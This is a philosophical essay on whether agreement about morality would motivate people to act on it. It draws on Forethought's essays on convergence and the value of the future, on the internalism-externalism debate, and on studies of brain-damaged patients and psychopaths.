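# The gap between agreeing on what is right and being motivated to do it

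## The question and the terms it needs

People often judge that they ought to do something and then do not do it. For example, everyone in a rich country might come to accept a duty to give part of their income to people in severe poverty, while most of them went on giving nothing. Philosophers have long argued about how this can happen, and some now ask about it on the largest scale. If people one day agree about right and wrong, perhaps with advanced AI to help them think, how far will they act on that agreement when they use great power and wealth?

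A good outcome would need four things that are easily confused: agreement, correctness, motivation and ability. The people in the imagined country agree, but they may be wrong. Perhaps the duty they believe in doesn't exist, or perhaps they owe more to animals or later generations, whom they have not considered. They plainly lack motivation, or enough of it to outweigh the other things they want the money for. Even if they were motivated, they would still need charities that work and a government that doesn't block the money. Any of the four can be missing while the others are present, so a society that is united, motivated and capable could still spend all its wealth on a mistake.

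In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse ask whether a whole society would work out what is best and then do it. They imagine a future in which AI systems reason better than people do, and those who decide how society goes are millions or even billions of times richer than people are today.

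### A mostly-great future

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), a companion essay, provides the scale for comparing futures. It assigns 0 to extinction and 1 to a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, scores at least 0.9, and a mostly-great future scores at least 0.5.

Gambles define the values between extinction and the best feasible future. If a coin toss between those two would be better than having some pleasant future for certain, the pleasant future is worth less than half of the best one and does not count as mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this test to what they call common-sense utopia, a future with a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, with no war, nature restored and very little animal suffering. Most people would surely refuse to stake that future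 on a coin toss. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that their own view is not intuitively obvious, but they conclude that common-sense utopia probably falls far short of mostly-great. On their account, only a narrow range of futures passes the halfway mark, so a society would have to aim at that range to reach it.

Part of their argument is that a single flaw could make a future far less valuable than it might have been. A rich and peaceful society might create vast numbers of digital minds and treat them as property. It might stay in one solar system when a galaxy of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable. It might fill the future with blissful beings who have no friends and know nothing, which would be very good if conscious experience is all that matters but close to worthless otherwise. The inhabitants of any of these worlds could be perfectly content, and so have no reason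 to notice that anything had gone wrong.

In a toy model, the value of the future is the product of five factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only 1/32, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the alternatives scores 0.034, around 7% of the roughly 0.48 scored by one at the 99.9th percentile. These results depend heavily on the factors being independent. If all five rose and fell together, because the same wise or foolish society determined them all, the average product would be 1/6, more than five times as high.

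Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue more systematically, from how value grows with resources. On a linear view, twice the resources put to the best use are twice as good. About 20 billion galaxies lie within reach, so an ideal society that never left the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Even a society that reached the other galaxies could fall far short, because the best uses of matter and energy probably produce far more value per unit than almost any other use.

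The two authors think that most views on which value levels off at an upper limit are less forgiving than they look. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, which very likely holds a vast number of other civilisations, then humanity's contribution covers such a small part of the value curve that the curve is almost straight there, and the view behaves like a linear one. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, much depends on how the view adds up good and bad things. If it scores them separately, treats them symmetrically, and counts common-sense utopia as mostly-great, then a single star system's worth of bad things, in a civilisation spread across every reachable star, is enough to bring the total below half. The forgiving version subtracts the bads from the goods before it applies a low limit, but this has an odd consequence. A million galaxies of bad things,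 balanced by a million galaxies of good ones, would count as mostly-great once somebody added one common-sense utopia around one star.

### Rejecting the narrow target

The argument assumes a moral view that can rank any two prospects and put numbers on the gaps between them, and a reader could reject it on that ground, among others. In a note in *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the series, MacAskill (2025) acknowledges that most people today probably have no such ordering, and leaves their views out of the discussion. The same note describes someone who thinks the future is about as good as it can get so long as they, their family and their friends live good lives and the rest is not abjectly bad. For that person, many different futures would be good enough, and the world could reach one with hardly anyone trying to.

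Moorhouse adds two positions to the list in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for debate about doing good. Someone might care mainly that their own part of the future goes as they wish and that nothing morally repugnant happens elsewhere. Someone else might value things that other people would give up little to provide, and so expect to get them by bargaining. He thinks such positions may be harder to defend than they first appear, but not hopeless.

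The essays compare a near-best future to a small island that a ship must find but will probably miss. A reader on that thread accepts that the target is narrow, but asks why we shouldn't instead work on improving the ship, so that it moves reliably into better waters. This is reasonable advice, but it doesn't remove the gap between belief and motive, because people who know which futures are better may still not care to pursue them.

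Weak motives do more harm if only a narrow range of futures is nearly as good as the best. Half-hearted people could stumble into a wide range, but they would miss a narrow one and lose almost all the possible value. This conclusion depends heavily on measuring a future's value by which gambles between the best future and extinction would be worth taking in its place. Anyone who would never trade common-sense utopia for a coin toss between those two outcomes has grounds to doubt the conclusion.

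### Convergence that is widespread, accurate and motivational

Even if the target is narrow, a society that wants to reach it might do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand correctly what makes a future good and care enough to act on it. They call this "WAM-convergence", for widespread, accurate and motivational. "Widespread" refers to people with power, so agreement among a billion people without any would not make the convergence widespread. "Accurate" is demanding, because one serious error may lose most of the future's value. People need not be motivated at the start, since they might become motivated as they reflect.

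The phrase "reasonably good conditions" covers ability, since it means that nothing major stands in the way of people who want to act. In a summary of the essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, Will MacAskill states explicitly that future decision-makers must avoid all major moral mistakes, want to promote good outcomes, and be able to promote them.

If anybody who reflected well enough would find the right moral view and be moved by it, then it hardly matters how many people do the reflecting. Even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future, because the dictator would work out what is valuable, come to want it, and have the means to bring it about. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read early drafts believed something like this. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not, but the case is a useful test of what a person thinks about moral motivation.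 A single ruler has nobody to agree with, so the outcome depends on whether the ruler would reach the correct view and be motivated to act on it.

### Wanting what is right, whatever it is

Moorhouse and MacAskill use two Latin terms from philosophy to specify the kind of motive they have in mind. Their example is Alice, who wants to do what is best. This could mean that she wants to help the poor, fight racism or support a friend, and happens to believe that this is the best thing to do. If she learned that something else was better, she would carry on as before. Alice is then motivated to do good *de re*, "of the thing itself". Or it could mean that she wants to do whatever is best, so the same discovery would change her behaviour. This is motivation *de dicto*, "of what is said", and it also gives her a reason to find out what is best.

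Ordinary speech has the same ambiguity. When Bob asks to speak to the manager, he means the manager *de re* if he wants to chat with a friend who happens to be the manager, and *de dicto* if he has a complaint for whoever holds the post. In the country of non-givers, a few people do give money to a dogs' home because they love dogs. Their generosity is real, but it is little evidence of what they would do if they learned that the money could do far more good somewhere they had no feeling for.

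WAM-convergence requires *de dicto* moral motivation, which means caring about rightness as such. If the target is narrow and few people know yet where it lies, people devoted to particular causes would hit it only by coincidence. Philosophers have long complained that there is something fetishistic about caring about rightness as such when one could care about the people concerned. MacAskill acknowledges this bad reputation, citing Bernard Williams for the classic discussion, but replies that a mostly-great future may still need some people with this motive. His reply doesn't settle whether the motive is admirable or whether many people have it. On the second question, the Forethought essay claims that people today do not generally act as if they were ignorant of moral facts and keen to discover them, but instead want more of the things they already like, including their own power.

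### Realism, antirealism and the verdict

MacAskill defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, which are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If moral realism is right, a whole society can agree on a moral question and be wrong.

Moral antirealism is the view that there are no objective moral facts. MacAskill suggests that antirealists can still speak of a "correct" view, meaning the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

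Whether realism or antirealism is true changes where the difficulty lies. Moorhouse and MacAskill think WAM-convergence is more likely under realism, since people would be more likely to end up with the same, correct beliefs. But the correct view might be far from what people want, and philosophers disagree about whether believing it would motivate them to act on it. Internalists hold that a moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation with it, which externalists deny. Under antirealism, motivation is easier because what is right lies close to what a person already cares about, but agreement is harder. Two people could both arrive at classical utilitarianism after reflection, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most happiness, and still differ over which experiences are the happiest. If the target is narrow, that difference alone could lead each to see the other's ideal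 future as a waste.

So the two authors judge WAM-convergence unlikely either way. They put more hope in a minority, possibly a very small one, that reaches the right view, cares about it, and bargains with everyone else, which is known as moral trade. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised that estimate to nearly 10% because of the arguments for convergence and trade, then lowered it to 5 to 10% after closer analysis.

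That range is an expected value, measured as a share of the value of the best feasible future, and not the probability of reaching that future. A 7% chance of the best feasible future, with nothing of value otherwise, would fall within it, and so would the certainty of a future worth 7% of the best. MacAskill calls the range his best guess, with what he describes as a big caveat, that he is setting aside the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse warns against picturing low-percentage futures as barren, since a world at a tiny fraction of the best could still hold more joy and freedom than humanity has ever known.

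The estimate affects what people should work on. In MacAskill's example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and its future if it survives is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would then add 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72%, or 36 times as much. This compares only the size of the two problems, and MacAskill is much less sure that anyone knows how to make progress on improving the surviving futures.

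### When the motive is there and the outcome is not

Even if the pessimism about motives is mistaken, and most people with power do come to want what is best, they could still fail to achieve it. Humanity could go extinct, or a false belief about the facts could spread more easily than the truth and lead people with excellent motives to work hard at the wrong thing.

Competition between actors can also push the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, which Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls an evolutionary future. The rise of agriculture is the historical precedent, because competitive pressure brought it about without anyone deciding on it. Good motives are a weak defence, since a group that holds back on principle may lose ground to one that does not. Assadi names three conditions that could in principle stop the pressure: a world government, strong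 coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid such a future without at least one of them.

The remaining obstacle is timing, because people may decide the most important matters before they agree on what is right, and in ways their successors cannot undo. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of space settlement. The first wave of expansion would capture essentially all the resources that civilisation will ever have, and a first-come, first-served rule could leave those resources with a tiny number of owners. Later generations might reach the right view and care about it a great deal, but own almost nothing they could use to act on it.

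## Whether a moral belief motivates by itself

In the country of non-givers, everyone accepts a duty to give part of their income to people in severe poverty, but most give nothing. Some philosophers think that if these people have no motivation at all to give, they do not really believe in the duty. Others think a person can sincerely hold a moral belief and not care about it. The disagreement matters to anyone who hopes that agreeing about morality would make a society behave better, although we would learn less about people's behaviour from settling it than we might hope.

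### Three claims in conflict

The debate turns on a puzzle about three claims, each of them plausible taken alone:

- Moral judgments are beliefs.
- Moral judgments necessarily motivate, so nobody can sincerely judge an action right and have no motivation to do it.
- Beliefs alone never motivate.

Someone who judges that slavery is wrong seems to be describing how things are, and her judgment can be right or mistaken, like any other belief. Yet most people would doubt her sincerity if she had no reluctance to own a slave. Ordinary beliefs don't motivate by themselves in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006, revised 2016) gives the example of a person who can believe that an antibiotic will cure an infection and have no inclination to take it. She must also think that she has the infection, and want to be rid of it or judge that she ought to treat it.

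The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, holds that beliefs alone never motivate. Faraci and McPherson (2016), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, explain its appeal with an analogy from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops for groceries from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If butter is on both lists but not in the cart, the man should put butter in the cart, while the detective should correct her list. Desires work like the shopper's list and beliefs like the detective's. If these are different jobs, it is hard to see how a belief could do both.

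Noncognitivists avoid the puzzle by denying that moral judgments are beliefs. On their view, someone who judges it right to give is expressing an attitude in favour of giving, which is much closer to a desire, so she already has the motive. Externalists such as Peter Railton, Richard Boyd and David Brink deny that moral judgments necessarily motivate. They think a judgment moves a person only with the help of a separate desire, which she may lack. Anti-Humeans, including Thomas Nagel and John McDowell, reject the Humean theory that beliefs alone never motivate. Some of them hold that believing it right to keep a promise moves a person directly, and others that the belief produces a desire, which then moves her. Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, mentions that one could also reject the Humean theory by treating moral judgments as a third kind of mental state, with some features of beliefs and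 some of desires.

Two philosophers do not fit this scheme neatly. Russ Shafer-Landau rejects both the Humean theory and the necessary link. He thinks moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, but may fail to when someone is exhausted or severely depressed. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), keeps all three claims in a refined form. He holds that to believe an action is right is to believe that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational. A person who believes this but has no desire to do it is irrational by her own standard, so a rational person who has the belief also has the desire.

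The three claims do not formally contradict each other. Everyone might have a standing desire to do what they ought, which would supply the motive whenever they made a moral judgment. But Faraci and McPherson ask why everyone capable of moral judgment would *necessarily* have that desire. They also describe Jon Tresan's way of reconciling the claims. Suppose we call any belief that someone holds on a Tuesday a "Tuesday belief". People necessarily hold Tuesday beliefs on Tuesdays, but that follows from the definition, not from their psychology. "Moral belief" may work the same way, with a belief counting as moral only while a motive accompanies it. Internalism would then be true, but people who stopped caring could keep the same belief about poverty, and it would just no longer count as a moral belief.

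Humeans point out that people who share a moral belief often differ in how motivated they are to act on it. For example, some people who believe that famine relief is a duty donate to Oxfam, while others feel no inclination to. Anti-Humeans reply that such people must differ in their other beliefs, or that competing motives interfere. Shafer-Landau supports the anti-Humean side with the case of a woman who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer and enrols in law school. She finds that the work doesn't interest her, and over a summer she discovers that she loves carpentry. He thinks a false belief about her desires led her to enrol. A Humean can answer that she wanted to please her parents or gain prestige, and the example gives no way to tell which explanation is correct.

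Neuroscience has not settled the question either. In a 2010 survey of the field, Timothy Schroeder, Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols argue that beliefs do not appear to control moral behaviour independently of desire. But May (2012) observes in *Moral psychology, empirical work in* that research of this kind would show only that a desire comes before any normal action. Many anti-Humeans already accept that. They disagree with Humeans about whether the desire must also come before the moral belief, which the findings do not show.

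### How strong a motive internalists claim

The case for internalism starts from what people expect of each other. In Smith's example, a friend convinces him that he should give to World Vision, a charity collecting door to door for famine relief. When the collector knocks, the friend will expect Smith to give. If he doesn't, she will look for a special explanation, such as a change of mind or weakness of will. She would not be puzzled in the same way if he had concluded only that giving was good etiquette.

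Smith thinks internalists, unlike externalists, can also explain why motives so reliably follow a change of mind. Suppose a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced that abortion is permissible. Her friends will expect her to stop protesting, at least if she is a good and strong-willed person. An internalist can say that her new judgment brought the new motive with it. Smith argues that an externalist has to explain the change by a general desire to do whatever is right, and he regards such a desire as a fetish.

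None of this shows how strong the motive is, and internalists have made very different claims about its strength. Plato made the boldest, at least as J. L. Mackie read him. The philosopher-kings of the *Republic* can hold unchecked power because they know the Form of the Good, and that knowledge will overrule any contrary inclination. If this strong internalism were true, the global dictator whom Forethought's readers had in mind would need only to find out what was right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers apparently all reject the idea that moral motives ordinarily override the rest. (The same article uses "strong internalism" for a different claim, that a moral judgment can motivate without any accompanying desire, however feebly.)

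Most internalists today hold a much weaker view, which Faraci and McPherson call Simple Internalism. On this view, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it, though her other desires may outweigh it. The view is hard to refute because the motivation can be very weak. Critics bring up a severely depressed man who knows he ought to help a friend but cannot summon any wish to. Internalists can reply that he does have the wish, but it is too faint for even him to notice. This reply makes the theory less significant, because such a faint motive wouldn't do much good.

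Other internalists accept that the depressed man has no motive, and make the link between moral judgment and motivation conditional. Smith holds that a moral judgment motivates anyone who is practically rational. James Dreier requires only that the person be psychologically normal. The two conditions classify people differently. Faraci and McPherson explain rationality here as coherence among a person's own attitudes. The depressed man fails this test because he can't bring himself to do even what he judges would make him feel better. The normality condition rests on the idea that one can imagine someone unmoved by a moral judgment only against a background in which such judgments usually do motivate, not on how common a condition is. The depressed man presumably once responded to his moral judgments like anyone else.

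Both conditional versions have trouble with a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A woman works for twenty years to help the sick and poor because she judges that she ought to. Then she decides she has done enough. She still judges that she ought to help, but she no longer has any motivation to, though she is neither depressed nor confused. Some philosophers respond with deferred internalism, on which her present judgment can lack a motive so long as suitably connected judgments, such as her own earlier ones, have one.

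The judgments connected to motivation might also belong to other people. Faraci and McPherson imagine Anethicalia, a planet whose inhabitants speak a language like English and often say that they "ought" to save the dying and care for their children, though the thought never motivates any of them. Some philosophers conclude that the Anethicalians have no ethical concepts. This community-level version of internalism allows any number of individuals to be unmotivated, provided that their linguistic community as a whole is motivated. A weaker version allows a whole community to lose its motivation and still have ethical concepts, because its members were once motivated.

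### The amoralist

Externalists rest much of their case on the amoralist, a person who makes moral judgments and is wholly indifferent to them. Internalists must say that no such person could exist, or at least no rational or normal one. Externalists think such a person is easy to imagine, and that this is enough to show that moral judgments don't necessarily motivate.

R. M. Hare gave the classic internalist reply, which is that an apparent amoralist uses moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. For example, a criminal who feels no remorse might tell the judge he knows that what he did was wrong because he wants a lighter sentence. On Hare's view, he means only that other people call it "wrong". He has not made a moral judgment of his own, so his indifference is not a counterexample to internalism.

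This works for the criminal, but it is hard to extend to everyone. The aid worker meant what she said for twenty years, and nothing suggests that her words changed their meaning when she lost interest. Faraci and McPherson add a case they say is familiar to every vegan philosopher. People often tell these philosophers that they are sure they should give up animal products but feel no motivation to, and the philosophers often take them to be sincere. An internalist can still insist that these people have some slight motive, or that they are being irrational. But claiming that they must be insincere or must have misunderstood "ought", just because they are unmoved, assumes that internalism is true.

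Sigrún Svavarsdóttir developed the externalist case in "Moral Cognitivism and Motivation" (1999). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she starts by observing that moral judgments affect people's feelings and actions to widely varying degrees, and she thinks internalists have to show that a necessary link exists between judgment and motivation. She also tries to explain why the link is usually reliable. On her account, good people desire to be moral, which includes being honest, fair and kind. When such a person concludes that she ought to help someone, this desire leads her to want to help, and she may later keep wanting to help without relying on the desire to be moral. She can therefore comfort a friend without thinking "this is the right thing to do", which is part of Svavarsdóttir's answer to Smith.

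Brink argues that the link between moral belief and motivation can be contingent but still deep. If Hume was right that sympathy is a central part of human nature, then most people will have some desire to do what they think morality requires. Others can rely on that desire, even though not everyone has it and it doesn't always outweigh other desires. Faraci and McPherson suggest that several motives are involved, including prudence, kindness, respect, concern for particular people and the wish to act justifiably. Most decent people have most of these, but in different proportions, which would explain why moral judgments usually motivate people but do so unevenly. The would-be vegans fit this account well, because few of the usual motives apply in their case. It is hard to feel much for distant animals, or to feel that drinking milk is wrong.

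People often fail to distinguish the judgment that *morality* requires something from the judgment that one ought, all things considered, to do it. Separating the two makes an amoralist easier to accept. Someone might agree that morality requires her to give away half her income, but conclude that she has better reasons not to. Her lack of interest in giving then seems much less strange. It is harder to imagine someone who concludes that she ought, all things considered, to give and still doesn't care. But Faraci and McPherson describe a possible case, in which doing what she ought would override everything a woman cares about, so the prospect is awful to her. A society could therefore agree completely about what morality requires while many of its members denied that this settled what to do.

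### Patients with brain damage

Roskies thinks real amoralists exist. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (Roskies, 2003), she calls patients with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, "walking counterexamples" to internalism. Clinical studies describe them as normal in intelligence and reasoning, and able to judge what one should do in social and moral situations. But they have great difficulty behaving accordingly, a condition researchers have called acquired sociopathy. They also lack the change in the skin's electrical conductance that other people show in response to emotionally charged stimuli. Roskies takes the missing response as evidence that the patients have no motivation to act on their judgments.

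In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006), Roskies proposes that people need this part of the brain to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. She thinks it also links moral thinking to the systems for emotion and motivation in healthy adults, so damage in adulthood breaks that link but leaves the beliefs in place. She compares the patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who have trouble forming new memories but still have their old ones. Nobody doubts that those people know who they are. If she is right, the link between moral belief and motivation depends on a brain connection that injury can break.

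Michael Cholbi objects that the patients may not hold the moral beliefs they express. He thinks they could reason well about morality by merely supposing that things are right or wrong, as anyone can reason from a premise they do not accept. Roskies replies that supposition could not explain their answers. Someone who thinks only that *if* slavery is wrong, then selling people is wrong, could not say whether selling people is wrong. The patients answer such questions as other people do, so they must accept some moral claims outright.

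Cholbi also argues that the patients are poor at working out what others believe, which makes their reports of their own beliefs unreliable. Roskies answers that people can know their own beliefs without being able to attribute them to anyone else. For example, Pierre de Fermat knew he believed his last theorem, but would have had no grounds for thinking anybody else did. Her replies to Cholbi seem strong to me, at least on whether the patients have moral beliefs.

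The claim that the patients have no moral motive is much less secure. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argue that the patients do have some motivation when they make moral judgments. Bruni (2012) accepts that they make such judgments but not that Roskies has proved her case, and points out that people may break moral rules because they have no moral motive, because they lack the other motives that usually help them keep the rules, or because another desire is stronger than their moral motive. Bad behaviour alone cannot show which of these happened. Nor can a missing skin response, if a person can have a mild wish to do something without measurable arousal. Schroeder, Roskies and Nichols also report the suggestion that the patients have no specifically moral problem, and that their general difficulties in life sometimes show up in moral situations. Roskies herself wrote in 2007 that the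 evidence was inconclusive because researchers had not yet done the best-designed tests.

The patients' moral judgments may also not be entirely normal. In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) found that the patients were impaired in judging people who mean to do harm. Earlier work had found them more willing than other people to endorse pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five. An internalist could say that the injury weakened the patients' motives and changed their judgments together, as internalists would expect. But unusual answers to some questions do not show that the patients make no moral judgments, and an internalist still has to explain their more ordinary answers.

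The age at injury seems to matter. Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, found that patients injured while growing up made more self-interested moral judgments. This fits Roskies's view that people need the region to learn morality. Patients with early injuries can also be violent, whereas those injured later are not. It is unclear whether the later group refrain from violence because their moral judgments still motivate them a little or merely out of habit.

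Even if Roskies is right about the patients, she has refuted only the claim that moral judgments motivate everyone. Conditional internalists claim only that these judgments motivate people who are practically rational, or psychologically normal, and they can say that the patients are not. Roskies replies that this makes internalism trivial. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, it is true by definition that rational people want to do it. Faraci and McPherson try to avoid this problem by treating rationality as coherence among all of a person's attitudes, not only moral ones. This gives conditional internalists a substantial claim to defend, but also lets them accept everything Roskies reports about the patients and keep their theory.

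### Psychopaths

Psychopaths might seem more likely to be real amoralists, since many commit serious crimes and appear to feel no remorse. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders from the same Dutch forensic hospital and 35 healthy men. Each man read 21 moral dilemmas and answered yes or no to a question like "Would you do this?" Seven dilemmas involved impersonal harms, such as flipping a switch that diverts a trolley, and 14 involved personal ones, such as pushing someone to his death to save others.

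All three groups said yes more often to impersonal harms than to personal ones, as did 672 Dutch speakers who took an online version. The groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.81). In a separate stress test, levels of the hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other men but not in the psychopaths. Cima and colleagues conclude that psychopaths understand the difference between right and wrong but do not care about it.

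I think the evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second, and neither half very firmly. Fourteen people is a small sample, and a failure to find a difference does not show that there is none. On eight of the 11 dilemmas in which a personal harm would benefit others, the psychopaths said yes more often on average than the comparison groups, and on four of those the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. But answers varied so much within each group that the researchers could not distinguish these gaps from chance. "Would you do this?" was also an odd question to use to measure moral judgment, because a man might do something he thinks is wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* treats choice and judgment separately and finds a difference only in choice.

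The study also did not measure whether the men's moral judgments motivated them. Their flat response to stress does not show that they were indifferent to right and wrong. Their crimes do not show this either, because the 23 other offenders, whose cortisol rose normally, had also committed crimes.

Other research is divided on whether psychopaths make unusual moral judgments. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) report that studies testing explicit moral judgment had not found consistent deficits. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* describes the evidence as mixed, though psychopaths very often do as well as other people at sorting things like theft and charity into wrong and right. *Rational, emotional, or both* cites a meta-analysis that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a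 review of research on moral dilemmas, however, reports that psychopathy has a well-replicated association with a preference for sacrificing one person to save more, and a very robust association with weaker sensitivity to moral norms.

The standard dilemmas may be part of the explanation. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that they test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything, and do not isolate judgments about causing distress. Psychopaths also tend to treat breaches of convention and of morality alike. In an example from Cima and colleagues, adult psychopaths typically judge wearing pyjamas to a restaurant to be as forbidden as hitting a waiter there for no reason. Some philosophers infer that psychopaths have impaired moral concepts, in which case psychopaths are not a counterexample to internalism. Others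 think that psychopaths reason badly about what to do in general, so a conditional internalist can count them as irrational. Roskies's patients are a harder case for internalists, because they seem to have no trouble telling morality from convention.

### What ordinary speakers think

If internalism is true of the concept of a moral judgment, we might expect the way people use the concept to reflect this. The philosopher Jesse Prinz cites a study that asked people about two marijuana smokers. The first says that smoking marijuana is wrong, but feels no guilt about doing it and has no negative attitude towards others who do. The second says that it isn't wrong, but feels guilty and thinks badly of other smokers. Most respondents concluded that the first smoker does not really think it is wrong, and that the second does.

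Prinz takes this as evidence that ordinary people regard emotions as necessary and sufficient for a moral attitude. It is weaker evidence for internalism than it first appears, because both people smoke, so the respondents credited someone with a moral belief that she regularly acts against. They seem to have been looking for guilt and disapproval, which may not bring any motivation to stop. Faraci and McPherson also cite 2015 work by Daniel Eggers as evidence that many people share the expectations Smith relies on, such as that someone who becomes convinced he should give to charity will do so.

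Findings like these can show what people *believe* about moral judgments, but those beliefs may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection to Prinz, who tries to avoid it in his other arguments by looking at moral judgments directly. He cites brain-imaging studies in which people enter emotional states when they make moral judgments, and experiments in which disgust makes their judgments harsher. If moral judgments consist of emotions, and emotions motivate, then moral judgments motivate. But one would also expect these results if emotions usually accompany moral judgments without being part of them, which an externalist can accept.

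### A population that agrees completely

Suppose everyone in the country of non-givers correctly believes that each adult ought to give £3,000 a year. If strong internalism were true, they would all give the money, so the country as first described could not exist. Hardly anyone defends strong internalism, so the interesting predictions come from the other views.

A weak internalist would expect every citizen to have some motive to give, but that motive may be only strong enough to outweigh the loss of £30. In that case, if the duty is all or nothing, nobody pays. If people can give part of what they owe, each gives £30, and the poor receive 1% of what everyone agrees they are owed. Either way, weak internalism is true of every citizen.

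Conditional internalists make a weaker claim. They expect a motive only in citizens who are practically rational or psychologically normal, and they could explain anyone else's complete lack of interest as a failure to meet that condition. This matters particularly where a few people hold most of the power, because even if moral judgments moved every normal person, a single ruler might not be normal. Community-level internalists don't expect a motive even in every normal citizen. On the looser form of their view, the whole country might once have cared about its duty to the poor and still agree that it has this duty long after everyone stopped caring.

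Noncognitivists can offer a little more, because on their view the citizens' agreement is partly an agreement in attitude, so people who agree already have something like a shared desire. But that desire can be weaker than the desire for a new car, and denying that moral judgments are beliefs does not strengthen it.

Externalists make no prediction until they know what else the citizens want. Citizens who want nothing that giving would satisfy will give nothing, even though they sincerely agree about the duty. But if most citizens have strong sympathy for the poor and want to be able to justify their lives to other people, and these motives together outweigh the loss of £3,000, then most will pay in full. So a country in which externalism is true could give a hundred times as much as one in which internalism is true, if these motives are strong enough.

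Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* is therefore right to say only that internalism would make it more likely that moral agreement would motivate people, and that nobody should be confident of it either way. A stronger claim would be unjustified partly because internalism would also give people a reason to avoid learning what is right. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that something like externalism may be at work when people come to believe they have an obligation to donate and still don't. But this behaviour fits weak internalism just as well, since those people may have a motive to donate that is outweighed by their other desires. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether they felt any motivation to donate, which their failure to donate doesn't show.

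People can measure and perhaps change the strength of a moral motive, but not whether moral belief necessarily produces one. The patchwork picture suggests that this strength will vary with what people agree on. Citizens who agree about their duties to their own children will also have sympathy, habit and their neighbours' good opinion to help them act, while those who agree about duties to distant animals may have almost nothing except the belief. Railton, writing from the externalist side, concludes that if people want morality to be taken seriously, they should ask how to change the way they live so that acting morally would more often serve the ends they already have.

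## When the right answer is unfamiliar or unwelcome

Sympathy, habit and the good opinion of neighbours all help people to fulfil a duty they grew up with, but they help much less with a duty nobody has heard of. Suppose the citizens of the country of non-givers start giving their £3,000 a year, and then discover that they ought to spend the money on helping farmed fish instead of poor people. Those who gave out of sympathy for the poor have no motive to change, while those who wanted to do what is right, whatever it turned out to be, have the same motive to help the fish as they had to help the poor.

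People can respond to some surprises without this *de dicto* motive. If a citizen cares about all suffering and learns only that fish suffer more than she thought, her existing concern will motivate her to act accordingly. But she might instead discover that she was wrong about what ultimately matters, for example that the survival of species matters far more than how any animal feels. If nothing she already cares about motivates her to protect species, she will carry on as before unless she wants to do what is right as such.

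MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that much past moral progress came about because mistreated groups argued, protested and went on strike. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter every day can't do that, and neither could digital minds designed to enjoy their servitude, or happy people who will never exist unless somebody creates them. When no victim can complain, the pressure to change has to come from people who want to know whether they are doing wrong.

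### Is it a fetish to want to do what is right?

When the protester outside the abortion clinic changes her mind and goes home, an externalist has to explain her new motive by a desire she had all along. It can't be her desire to prevent abortions, because she loses that one. Michael Smith thinks the only candidate is a desire to do whatever is right, and he doesn't think good people are motivated that way.

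But then her other moral concerns must come from that desire too. She would be honest, and look after her friends, only because she believed these things were right. Smith thinks that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of those around them, and that caring only about doing right would be a fetish. He draws on Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams says the man has "one thought too many" if he needs to reflect that morality permits him to favour her.

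*Smith on moral fetishism* (1997), a reply in the journal *Analysis*, rejects the argument and denies that externalists need a basic desire to do what is right in order to explain why motives follow judgments. Cuneo (1999), in *An Externalist Solution to the "Moral Problem"*, also argues that this part of Smith's case does not damage externalism. Externalists could explain the link by saying that feelings often produce moral judgments. The protester may have met women who needed abortions, and her sympathy for them may have changed both her judgment and her motive. This explanation works less well when someone reaches a judgment by argument alone, with no change of feeling, as people probably would with a very unfamiliar moral truth. An externalist should expect them to be slow to act on it, unless they also want to do what is right as such.

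The *Analysis* reply also denies that it is always morally better to care about the particular thing that is right. Hardly anyone would call it a fetish if a nurse at the end of a long shift felt nothing for an abusive patient but treated him gently because she thought she ought to.

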